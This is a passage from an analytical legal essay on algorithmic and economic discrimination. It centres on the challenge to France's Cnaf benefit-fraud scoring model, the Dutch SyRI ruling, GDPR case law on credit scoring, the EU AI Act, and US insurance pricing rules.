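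Many economically vulnerable people could also complain on another ground. Neven and colleagues built an indicator of economic vulnerability from an earlier survey and found that 67% of the vulnerable respondents were under 30, disabled or of non-European origin, compared with 49% of all respondents. The professionals in the study often preferred to rely on one of the better-known grounds, and saw adding economic vulnerability as a needless risk. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that poor people seldom face discrimination. Complaint numbers may also miss algorithmic cases, because a customer who sees only her own price cannot tell whether others were offered a lower one.

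The early decisions by the Défenseur des droits arose from complaints by people who could see what had happened to them. In one, a mayor had refused to let five children who lived in a hostel for homeless families enrol at school and eat in its canteen. Others concerned health professionals who turned away patients with state-subsidised health cover, and a mobile phone company that discriminated according to where customers had their bank accounts. In each case an objective fact, such as a hostel address or a benefit card, revealed poverty. These decisions are non-binding recommendations, so they are weak evidence of how often claimants would win in court. The later challenge to the French scoring of benefit recipients is unusual because it targets a statistical model.

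American source-of-income laws offer some evidence of what a ban does in practice. For a 2018 Urban Institute study, callers asked landlords in five areas whether they accepted housing vouchers. Landlords refused in 78% of cases in Fort Worth and 76% in Los Angeles, neither of which protected voucher holders at the time. The refusal rate was 15% in Washington, D.C., and 31% in Newark, which both had bans. But Philadelphia also had a ban, and landlords there still refused 67% of the time, so a ban evidently does not ensure compliance. Five places are too few to separate the effect of the laws from that of local housing markets.

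## What happened when the scoring of benefit recipients was challenged?

In October 2024, fifteen French organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the national family-benefits fund, Cnaf, from using a statistical model to score households and decide whom to inspect. They relied on economic vulnerability as a ground of discrimination. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, leads the case (no. 498440). The other claimants include Amnesty International France and the disability organisation APF France handicap, and ten more joined in November 2025.

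In January 2026 La Quadrature du Net expected the written phase to close at the end of the month, with a public hearing in the spring. In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), it also urged the judges to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, so that a ruling would apply across Europe. By then both sides had argued at length about whether a benefits agency may treat poverty as a sign of risk.

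### From a benefits file to a score

Cnaf's 101 local funds pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month its software analyses the data of more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores, according to a press release from ANAS, the social workers' association and one of the claimants. Low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income (RSA) or the disability allowance (AAH) all raised the score.

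As a member of parliament, Couturier described the calculation in a question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. The software gives each variable a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89, adds up the coefficients, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

This method is logistic regression, in which each coefficient multiplies the odds of the predicted event. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists the weights of the version that Cnaf introduced in January 2026. In the first of that version's two models, an average of more than €250 a month in activity bonus, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.7, and total benefits above €1,400 a month multiply them by 1.9. If a household's other characteristics give it a 5% risk, these two together raise the risk to about 21%. An income of twice the minimum wage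 would instead halve the odds and lower the risk to about 2.6%.

The model predicts overpayments of more than €600 over six months, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). A household that gets €90 a month cannot be overpaid by that much in six months. People who depend heavily on benefits would therefore score higher even if they made mistakes no more often than anyone else. The employer who defined good employees as rarely late had a similar problem.

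### What a high score leads to

A check can be intrusive. An inspector may come to the recipient's home, read any document there and question the neighbours. The claimants cite an official advisory body's account of inspectors counting toothbrushes in the bathroom. Cnaf told the court that a check merely obliges people to answer the inspector's requests.

Cnaf also gave the court figures on how many people it checked within twelve months of calculating their score. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, filed in December 2025, reports them:

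| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

Cnaf points to the 37% in the top band who were not checked, which it takes as a sign that staff decide and the software only advises. The claimants point to the steady rise. They also argue that the table understates the effect of the score because it combines local funds with different thresholds and includes all kinds of checks, although most checks triggered by a score are home visits. Minutes of a working group of Cnaf's ethics committee, published by Cnaf (2025), support the claimants on one point, recording that inspectors see the files ranked by score and check the top 1% almost without exception.

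This dispute is mainly about Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It matters less for the discrimination claim, because a practice can disadvantage a group if the score makes a check more likely, even when a person makes every final decision.

Cnaf stresses that scores trigger less than 1% of its 31.5 million yearly checks. But most of the 31.5 million are automatic data comparisons, which recipients may never notice. In 2024, inspectors carried out 2.5 million checks on documents or in person, and the model triggered 6.5% of these, or roughly 160,000.

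### Who gets the high scores

In October 2025, Cnaf's statistics department gave the ethics committee a study of the households that Cnaf's models target. Some of the claimants sit on that committee and filed the study with the court. The study compares all recipient households in 2024 with those in the top 5% of scores under the 2018 model then in use, and with those that Cnaf checked because of their score.

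| Household | Share of all households | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the minimum income | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the activity bonus | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives over €600 a month in benefits | 31% | 60% | 66% |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Lone parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| of which lone mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
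| of which lone fathers | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |

Cnaf replied that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The claimants answer that the department studied all recipients, not a sample. They also reject the objection that the top 5% is too wide a group. In 2021 the scores led to 254,158 checks, about 1.9% of households, and La Quadrature du Net thinks it very unlikely that the pattern disappears within that narrower group. For the 2018 model, the last column of the table is better evidence because it counts the checks themselves.

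Cnaf also told the court that its targeting tends "by construction" to fall more on low-income households than on well-off ones, though less on households with no income at all. It added that selecting households at random or by the size of their benefit would also spread checks unevenly across groups. The claimants treat the statement about low-income households as an admission. It makes the disadvantage hard to deny, but the targeting is indirect discrimination only if Cnaf cannot justify it.

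### Are benefit recipients "economically vulnerable"?

Cnaf also argued that the law does not protect some of the people concerned, because being a student, being economically inactive or receiving housing benefit is not a prohibited criterion.

EU law offers little help here because, in social security, it prohibits discrimination only on grounds of ethnic origin and sex. The claim about poverty therefore depends on the French statute of 2008, which also lists family situation, disability and health. The statute requires that the economic vulnerability be apparent or known to the person who discriminates, and Cnaf meets this condition because it knows what its recipients earn.

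The claimants reply to Cnaf that anyone who receives a social benefit is indisputably economically vulnerable, and that inactive people are vulnerable because they have no income. Both claims are too broad. Some family benefits go to comfortable households, and the official category of inactive people includes pensioners and the spouses of high earners. The first claim might even hurt the claimants' case, because if every recipient is economically vulnerable, no comparison among the recipients Cnaf scores could show that it treats vulnerable people worse.

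The argument is stronger if it covers only people on the minimum income. This benefit goes only to people with very little, and in April 2025 it was €646.52 a month for a single person. Households on the minimum income make up 13% of recipient households and 51% of the households checked because of their score. A court could accept that people on the minimum income are protected without deciding anything about students or families on housing benefit.

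Under the 2018 model, households with incomes of one to two times the minimum wage made up 30% of recipients but 69% of score-based checks. In the first of the two 2026 models, an income between 0.6 and 1.5 times the minimum wage raises the odds slightly. So scores don't simply rise as income falls. Low-paid workers, whose benefits change with their earnings, also score high, and it is less obvious that they have the "particular" vulnerability the statute requires.

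### Lone mothers and direct discrimination

The claimants also accuse Cnaf of direct discrimination by sex. They had no access to the 2018 model, so they relied on the weights of the 2014 model. That model multiplied the odds by 1.85 for a widowed, divorced or separated person whose family situation had changed once in the past 18 months, and by 1.55 if there were children over 19. Women head about 95% of the lone-parent households that receive benefits, compared with 80% of lone-parent households in the general population. The claimants conclude that a criterion aimed at lone parents is inextricably linked to sex, just like a refusal to hire pregnant women.

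This is one of their weaker arguments. About one in twenty of these lone parents is a man, so the link between lone parenthood and sex falls short of the exact correspondence that British courts require, although the EU Court of Justice has not clearly insisted on that. The study also suggests that lone fathers fare no better than lone mothers. They make up about 1% of households but 5% of score-based checks, which is at least as disproportionate as the figures for mothers, even allowing for rounding. It seems the model disproportionately flagged lone parents, who are mostly women. That is a typical case of indirect discrimination, which Cnaf may try to justify.

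French law also lists family situation as a protected ground, so the claimants do not need to rely on sex. But arguing sex discrimination brings in EU law, so the French court could refer questions to the Court of Justice of the EU.

In January 2026 the claimants argued that the newly published model also directly discriminates by economic vulnerability, because it raises the score of people who get the minimum income or the activity bonus. Cnaf had already answered this kind of argument by saying that it needs such facts to work out what it owes people. The claimants reply that using someone's income to calculate her benefit does not treat her worse, but using it to decide whether to send an inspector does. They are surely right that the same fact can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. But whether the discrimination counts as direct matters less for poverty than for sex,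 because the French statute lets a defendant justify even direct differentiation by economic vulnerability if the means are necessary and appropriate.

### Who has to prove it?

Cnaf argued that the usual rule shifting the burden of proof to the defendant did not apply, because the claimants were associations and not identified victims. The claimants cite *Feryn* (2008), in which a Belgian anti-discrimination body sued a company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants. Although no rejected applicant had come forward, the EU Court of Justice shifted the burden to the company. The Court has let associations rely on the rule in later cases, provided that national law allows them to sue.

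Another difficulty is that the 1978 directive on sex equality in social security has no rule on the burden of proof. The claimants answer that the Court of Justice shifted the burden in sex discrimination cases, starting with *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, before any directive required this. In case the Conseil d'État had doubts, they drafted two questions for the Court of Justice, asking whether the burden also shifts under the 1978 directive and whether organisations that do not represent a direct victim can rely on this rule. Neither question concerns poverty, so answers in the claimants' favour would help lone mothers first, and would help people on the minimum income only if the Conseil d'État chose to interpret the French statute the same way.

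The burden of proof mattered especially because Cnaf kept the 2018 model secret. The French commission on access to documents had accepted Cnaf's refusal to publish it because it thought publication could help people commit fraud. The claimants pointed out that under Cnaf's reasoning nobody could ever prove that the current model discriminated. They asked the judges to order disclosure and cited *Barel* (1954), in which a minister refused to hand over the files on candidates he had barred from a civil service examination, and the Conseil d'État took the candidates' allegations as proven.

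### The rights defender's opinion

The Défenseur des droits submitted an opinion to the court on 3 October 2025 (no. 2025-177) that largely sided with the claimants, though on a narrower basis than theirs. According to the passages in La Quadrature du Net's reply, it found their evidence sufficient to presume indirect discrimination and said they could not be expected to produce details of a model they had no way of seeing. It also rejected Cnaf's claim that a check has no significant effect on people, reasoning that a check intrudes on private life and can make someone feel like a suspect.

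On justification, the opinion found that Cnaf had not given enough information to show that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to reach its goals. It accepted that those goals, managing public money soundly and fighting fraud, were legitimate. The claimants' brief says the rights defender found no legitimate aim, but the passage it quotes says the opposite.

The difference matters because the claimants' argument about the aim is not very strong. They say that the model looks for overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and that lawmakers cannot make benefit rules complicated and then use the resulting mistakes to justify inspecting poor people. That is a fair complaint about policy, but recovering money paid by mistake is an ordinary task for a benefits agency, and a court would probably accept it as legitimate.

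The opinion does not bind the Conseil d'État. In an April 2026 report on benefit fraud, the Défenseur des droits again described the justification for the differences in treatment as approximate.

### Would accuracy justify the checks?

Cnaf's best argument is that the model follows real risk. It told the court that the model is meant to capture the particular distribution of risks. Testing this for lone parents would mean comparing their share of checks with their share of large overpayments.

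According to the table, lone parents account for 16% of households but 49% of score-based checks, so Cnaf checked them about five times as often as other households. The checks would be proportionate to the risk only if lone parents also accounted for about 49% of large overpayments. If their share is much smaller, the model leads to more checks on them than their overpayments alone would explain.

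Even an accurate model will often do that. Suppose that 16,000 of 100,000 households are lone parents, and that large overpayments occur in 5% of the lone-parent households (800) and 2% of the others (1,680). Lone parents then account for 32% of large overpayments. If the fund can check 2,000 households and knows nothing else about them, random checks would find about 50 large overpayments, while checking only lone parents would find 100. Checking only lone parents is more efficient and is based on correct figures, but it means that lone parents undergo every check and that 1,900 of the 2,000 families checked have no large overpayment.

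A court would accept this if it asked only whether the model is accurate, but to decide whether the model is necessary, it would want to know what the extra 50 cases are worth and whether a milder method comes close. The claimants suggest random checks, or criteria that staff derive from known patterns of fraud. Members of parliament have proposed something similar in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, which would have inspectors choose files at random, regardless of income, family situation or benefits, unless there are signs of fraud. According to the November 2025 minutes of Cnaf's working group, a debate on random checks will be hard to avoid. The minutes also record that the Council of Europe has advised against targeting models since 2017.

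Cnaf could also have the model predict overpayments as a percentage of what a household receives, instead of overpayments above €600. The size of the benefit would then lose much of its influence. The fund would probably recover less money, and the size of that loss would be the most important figure for assessing necessity.

### The model of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, shortly before the written phase closed, Cnaf published the source code of a new model. Cnaf had to replace the old model anyway, because income declarations for two of the main benefits have been pre-filled since March 2025. One model uses 17 variables and covers the periods before that change, and another uses 11 and covers the periods after it.

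Cnaf says that it left out nationality, gender, address and place of residence to limit the risk of discrimination. It also dropped data on behaviour, such as how often people log in to their account. An earlier version had used the number of e-mails a person sent, and the claimants had attacked such variables as irrelevant. The disability allowance is not on the published lists either.

Cnaf removed place of residence from the score but kept economic situation, which it describes as "unavoidable". French law lists place of residence and economic vulnerability side by side. The practical reason for treating them differently is that a fund can predict overpayments without an address, but the size of a benefit is a good indicator of how large a mistake could be. That makes economic data useful but doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

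According to La Quadrature du Net, the October 2025 study also covered the new model, which leaves out the sensitive variables, and still found that lone mothers, couples with a foreign partner and people on the minimum income were overrepresented among the top scores. The model does not use nationality, but it does use income, benefits and the ages and activities of children, which differ between groups.

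In case the court found the old model lawful, the claimants asked it to at least end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. French administrative judges can do this when the facts have changed since the challenged decision.

### SyRI and the poor districts

A Dutch court had stopped a comparable system in 2020 without ruling on discrimination. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) let municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority pool their data on the residents of an area to look for fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, debts, housing and benefits. Names were replaced with codes, and software compared the data against a risk model. When it flagged someone, the authorities could decode the name and investigate, and did not have to tell the person.

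The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, wrote to the court to support the claimants, a coalition of civil rights organisations. He objected that whole poor neighbourhoods came under suspicion while nobody looked at richer ones in the same way.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither residents nor judges could check how the system reached its results. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections, for example based on lower socio-economic status or a migration background, and it could not tell whether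 the state had dealt with that risk. It said that using the system in problem districts was not in itself disproportionate. The government did not appeal.

Relying on privacy helped the claimants because they needed no statistics or comparison group, and the ruling removed the system's legal basis for everyone. However, the state lost because of its secrecy, so it could in principle have published the model, added safeguards and used it in the same districts again. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a broader law on data sharing between authorities, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The court's reasoning would also be of limited use against Cnaf's new model, because its weights are now public, and it fits the secret 2018 model better.

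### Low income as a warning sign

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should examine. The checks were part of a scandal in which the authority wrongly ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In November 2021 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that a low income raised an applicant's risk score. The government said this was because poorer parents receive more childcare benefit, so a mistake leads to a larger repayment. Cnaf's threshold of €600 has the same effect.

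The model had also used nationality. The Dutch data protection authority called that discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it had processed applicants' nationality; the fine did not concern income.

A complaint about income was possible under Dutch law. The Equal Treatment Act does not list income, but Article 1 of the constitution forbids discrimination on "any other grounds whatsoever", and it binds the tax authority. A bigger obstacle was that parents did not know about the indicator until the authority had stopped using the model. The students DUO had inspected were in a better position because investigators could link their risk profile to migration background.

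### What it helps to have poverty on the list

Agencies and regulators in both countries treated income as a normal part of a risk model and nationality as something that should be left out. Cnaf treated income this way even though economic vulnerability is a protected ground in French law. The difference arises partly because an agency that pays benefits to poor people has to know who is poor, and partly because the law leaves room to justify treating people differently based on poverty but almost none based on ethnicity.

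The protected ground in French law still mattered, because it gave people on the minimum income a claim of their own and let the rights defender ask Cnaf to justify checking them so often. In the SyRI judgment, bias against poor people was only one of the risks of a secret system. In the childcare case, the authority had to answer for its use of nationality, and income came up mainly in newspapers and in parliament.

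None of these cases tested Alston's complaint that the state scrutinizes poor people so much more closely than everyone else. The claimants in the Cnaf case compare benefit recipients with other benefit recipients, because Cnaf scores only them. If a family on the minimum income objected that it faces home visits while a household that underpays its taxes by the same €600 does not, a court would probably hold that their situations are not comparable, because they deal with different agencies under different rules.

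## Which other laws apply without a protected characteristic?

The Dutch court that stopped SyRI relied on the right to private life, so nobody had to prove discrimination against any group. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act, consumer law and insurance law can also help people whom equality statutes do not protect. Most of these laws give people information or a chance to contest the decision with an employee, but do not change the refusal or the price. A few restrict the decision itself, and most of those are American insurance rules.

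### What data protection law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost every organisation in the EU that uses information about identifiable people, and the UK has kept its own version. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, to use no more than they need, and to keep it accurate. European data protection authorities have advised that the fairness requirement rules out unfair discrimination, without limiting this advice to a list of traits.

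In theory, a customer could argue that the burglary premium is unfair processing of her address. But a home insurer needs the address anyway, and courts have not developed the fairness principle into a test for prices. Courts seem more likely to use the principle against a company that hides or misdescribes what it does with data than against an accurate surcharge.

The GDPR also has a gap between data collection and the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a model in which 80% of the people in postal code 10017 pay their bills late. The GDPR covers the customer files from which the firm learned this, and it applies again when the firm looks up an applicant's postal code and refuses her. But the 80% figure describes no identifiable person, so the model itself is not personal data. A resident who has never dealt with the firm cannot demand to see or correct the model, and if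 a former customer has her file deleted, the firm keeps what it learned from her. The gap is narrower for models that memorise parts of their training data, since those may still contain personal data.

Income and debt are personal data, but the GDPR gives them no special protection. Article 9 bans the use of data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The list does not include financial data. The preamble mentions "economic situation" among the things that profiling predicts, but omits it from the grounds on which companies should prevent discriminatory effects. A practical reason for this is that employers, banks, shops and tax offices routinely handle financial data, so a ban on using such data would need so many exceptions that little of it would remain.

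An address might sometimes count as sensitive data because of what it reveals. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone can infer a person's sexual orientation fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. A claimant could try the same argument about an address in a district where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group.

### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA,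 made the decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

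The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can ask for an employee to intervene, and she can give her view and contest the decision.

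These rights are useful to Alice, who must pay the €1,000 electricity deposit although she has never missed a bill. If software set the deposit with no human involvement, she can show an employee her payment record. The employee has to consider it properly, but Article 22 does not oblige the company to lower the deposit.

Article 22 probably does not apply to the customer with the burglary premium, because a surcharge of €30 a year does not affect her as much as the refusal of a loan would. The article also does not apply when staff really take the decision, as Cnaf says they do for its inspections.

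Data protection law can sometimes change the result for people with money problems. On the day of the *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU also ruled on how long credit agencies may keep records of people whom a court has released from their remaining debts. SCHUFA kept them for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), this storage breaches the GDPR. An agency that has deleted the record cannot lower the person's score because of it. Rules on protected characteristics would have helped that person less, since a lender can normally justify considering past insolvency.

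### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

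In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions, settling a long debate among scholars. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of the person's data it used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

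An applicant from postal code A might therefore learn that the lender would have accepted her if she had lived in the next postal code. In France, she would then have most of what she needs for a claim based on place of residence. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, she would know which census figures to look up. But if every district had the same ethnic mix, she would have no claim under that directive, even though she knew why the lender had refused her.

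Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Member states may not adopt a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The right has a practical weakness. When a model uses hundreds of variables, many different small changes would have reversed a refusal, and the company will be tempted to mention the least embarrassing one. It could tell the applicant, perhaps truthfully, that she would have passed with a longer employment record, and never mention her address. She cannot check whether her address also mattered, although regulators can.

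### Address data and the reform of the GDPR

German data protection law has long restricted scoring by address. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act allowed companies to use a score in contract decisions only if the data behind it were relevant and "not exclusively address data". A lender that scored applicants from postal code A on their postal code alone would have broken this rule, but it could have complied by adding the applicant's age.

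The German court in *SCHUFA* seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with the GDPR, and the government drafted a replacement, section 37a. The early 2026 draft banned address data from scoring without exception, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) opposed. The Bundestag adopted a new scoring rule on 17 April 2026, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, a motion from a Bavarian parliamentary group seeking an early review of the rule. An absolute ban like the draft's would help the applicant from postal code A even if every district had the same ethnic mix, because the lender could not rely on a score that used her address.

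Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states removed this change from an early compromise text. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks could start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until the Parliament and the Council adopt a change, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

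The UK has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if the company offers safeguards such as human review, and keeps the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Income is not sensitive data, so British companies now have more freedom to automate decisions based on income than on health.

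### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems. *Analysing the EU Ai Act’s Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) describes it as an enhanced product safety law that can only support non-discrimination law. However, Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, and two of these bans relate to poverty. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

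Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring and does not require a protected characteristic. The first three elements in this table must all be present, along with at least one of the two alternatives in the fourth.

| Element of the ban | Credit score used for a loan | Burglary premium |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period | Yes, if the score comes from an AI system | Doubtful if the insurer only looks up a postal code |
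| It does so by their social behaviour, or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics | Yes, mostly by payment history | Perhaps, but the burglars' behaviour is not the customer's |
| The score leads to worse treatment | Yes, a refusal or a higher interest rate | Yes, a higher price |
| The treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour | Normally no | Normally no, if the surcharge matches the claims |

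Therefore, neither practice is likely to be illegal social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reaches the same conclusion about credit assessment, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection, as long as they serve a legitimate purpose, use relevant data and have proportionate safeguards.

Data can probably be "unrelated" to lending even if they predict repayment. A lender could argue otherwise, but then the ban on using unrelated data would never apply to a model that predicts repayment successfully. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give an example of a banned practice in which a life insurer sets premiums with an AI system that uses customers' spending data from a bank. Such data may well predict something about a customer's health. They seem to count as unrelated because people provide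 them to run a bank account, and because life insurance does not depend on that kind of information.

By the same reasoning, a European home insurer would take a legal risk if it used AI to set burglary cover prices based on customers' debts, in the way that many American insurers base home insurance prices on credit history. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the regulators must judge each case on its facts.

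The last alternative may be more promising for the applicants from postal code A. The lender refuses 1,800 people who would have repaid, without looking at how any of them behaved, and a court could call that disproportionate. But the applicants would first have to convince the court that an address is a "personal characteristic" and that a one-off check is an evaluation "over a certain period".

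The ban also covers public bodies. According to ThePrint, it bars welfare agencies from scoring people on unrelated data such as origin. Cnaf can argue that the income and benefit data it uses to check benefits are related to that purpose.

Article 5(1)(b) is unusual in EU law because it names people's "social or economic situation". It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from that situation, or from age or disability, if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines give the example of software that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postal codes who are in serious financial trouble. The provision could stop a lender from pushing ruinous loans in a poor district, but not from refusing everyone there, because a refusal does not distort the applicant's behaviour.

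Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to the supervisory authority, but the Act gives an applicant no right to the loan.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches duties to them. Annex III lists three kinds that matter for poor people: systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them, systems that assess creditworthiness, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home and car insurance are not on the list, so these duties do not apply to the burglary premium.

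The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, and check the training data for bias. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use such a system. The assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they may suffer. These groups can include poor people, even if discrimination law does not protect them as a group. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. This right goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that an employee makes with the software's help.

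It is unclear whether suppliers must look for bias against poor people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, applies the duty to biases likely to harm health and safety, negatively affect fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The last category depends on the traits listed in discrimination law. The fundamental rights category is wider because the EU Charter names "property" and "social origin". A supplier that found its credit model refused poor people more often would probably argue that credit models are meant to do this.

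The same amendment makes it easier to find ethnic bias. The AI Act already let suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems. A lender could therefore check whether it refuses minority applicants more often than others. Testing a model for income bias does not need the exception, because financial data are not sensitive data.

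None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for older systems. Those on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If Cnaf's January 2026 model counts as high-risk and Cnaf does not significantly change its design, the fund could run it for more than four years before these duties apply.

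### Notices about personalised prices

Since May 2022, Article 6 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers before they buy if the sellers used automated decision-making to personalise the price. This applies to an online store that charges users of a certain browser more. The store must disclose that it personalised the price, but not that the browser was the reason or what other people pay.

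The rule does not cover prices that change with demand for everybody. It is less clear whether the rule covers the Princeton Review's practice of setting prices by ZIP code, because each customer's price depends on her own data but is the same for thousands of neighbours.

The Consumer Rights Directive originally excluded financial services. A later directive added a similar notice requirement for financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026. The requirement does not apply where a sector has its own rules on information before the contract, as insurance does, so a home insurer probably does not have to give the notice.

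New York was the first American state with a comparable rule. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires sellers who use personal data to set individual prices to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Retailers argued that the rule violated their freedom of speech by forcing them to publish a misleading warning. A federal judge rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the law took effect the next month. It exempts insurers and many financial companies, so it would not cover the burglary premium or most loans.

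Notices may still influence prices, because a store that has to display this sentence may decide personalised pricing is not worth the embarrassment. But a customer who needs the product and has no alternative gains little from learning that an algorithm set the price.

In 2026, Maryland restricted the practice, but only for groceries. Larger food shops and delivery services there may not use a shopper's personal data to charge her a higher price. The law still allows loyalty schemes and promotions, which limits its effect. Suppose a shop sells coffee for $5 and sends a $1 coupon only to customers who, its software predicts, would otherwise buy elsewhere. The other customers pay $1 more because of their data, although the shop has not raised anyone's price.

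California and New York also passed laws in 2025 against pricing software that competitors share. These laws target collusion between sellers and do not prohibit a seller from charging two customers different prices.

### Insurance rates in the United States

American states regulate insurance prices far more closely than European countries do. EU law generally forbids member states from requiring insurers to get their premiums approved in advance. In most American states, insurers must file their rates with a regulator, and the rates may not be excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory".

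Here, a rate is "unfairly discriminatory" if price differences do not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses, within practical limits. The standard compares price with cost, so no protected characteristic is needed. In the French example, the American standard would allow the surcharge of about €30, which matches the difference in expected claims, but not the €150 surcharge, unless the insurer could show other costs. An insurer might even have to defend charging both districts the same price, because their risks differ.

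Requiring premiums to reflect risk protects poor customers from being overcharged relative to their risk, and it rules out much personalised pricing. In 2014 Maryland's insurance regulator announced that insurers could not use price optimisation, which means raising a premium because a customer seems unlikely to switch. Other states followed. An insurer must charge two neighbours with the same risk the same premium, even if one of them never compares prices. No such rule applies to online stores that charge inattentive customers more.

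But the standard offers nothing against an accurate premium that makes poor people pay more. Many states have added rules on particular factors for that purpose, among others:

| State | Type of insurance | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Car | Driving record, mileage and years of experience must count for most; insurers may use claims in the area, with less weight; no credit history |
| Hawaii and Massachusetts | Car | No credit history |
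| Maryland | Home | No credit history, either to refuse a customer or to set the price |
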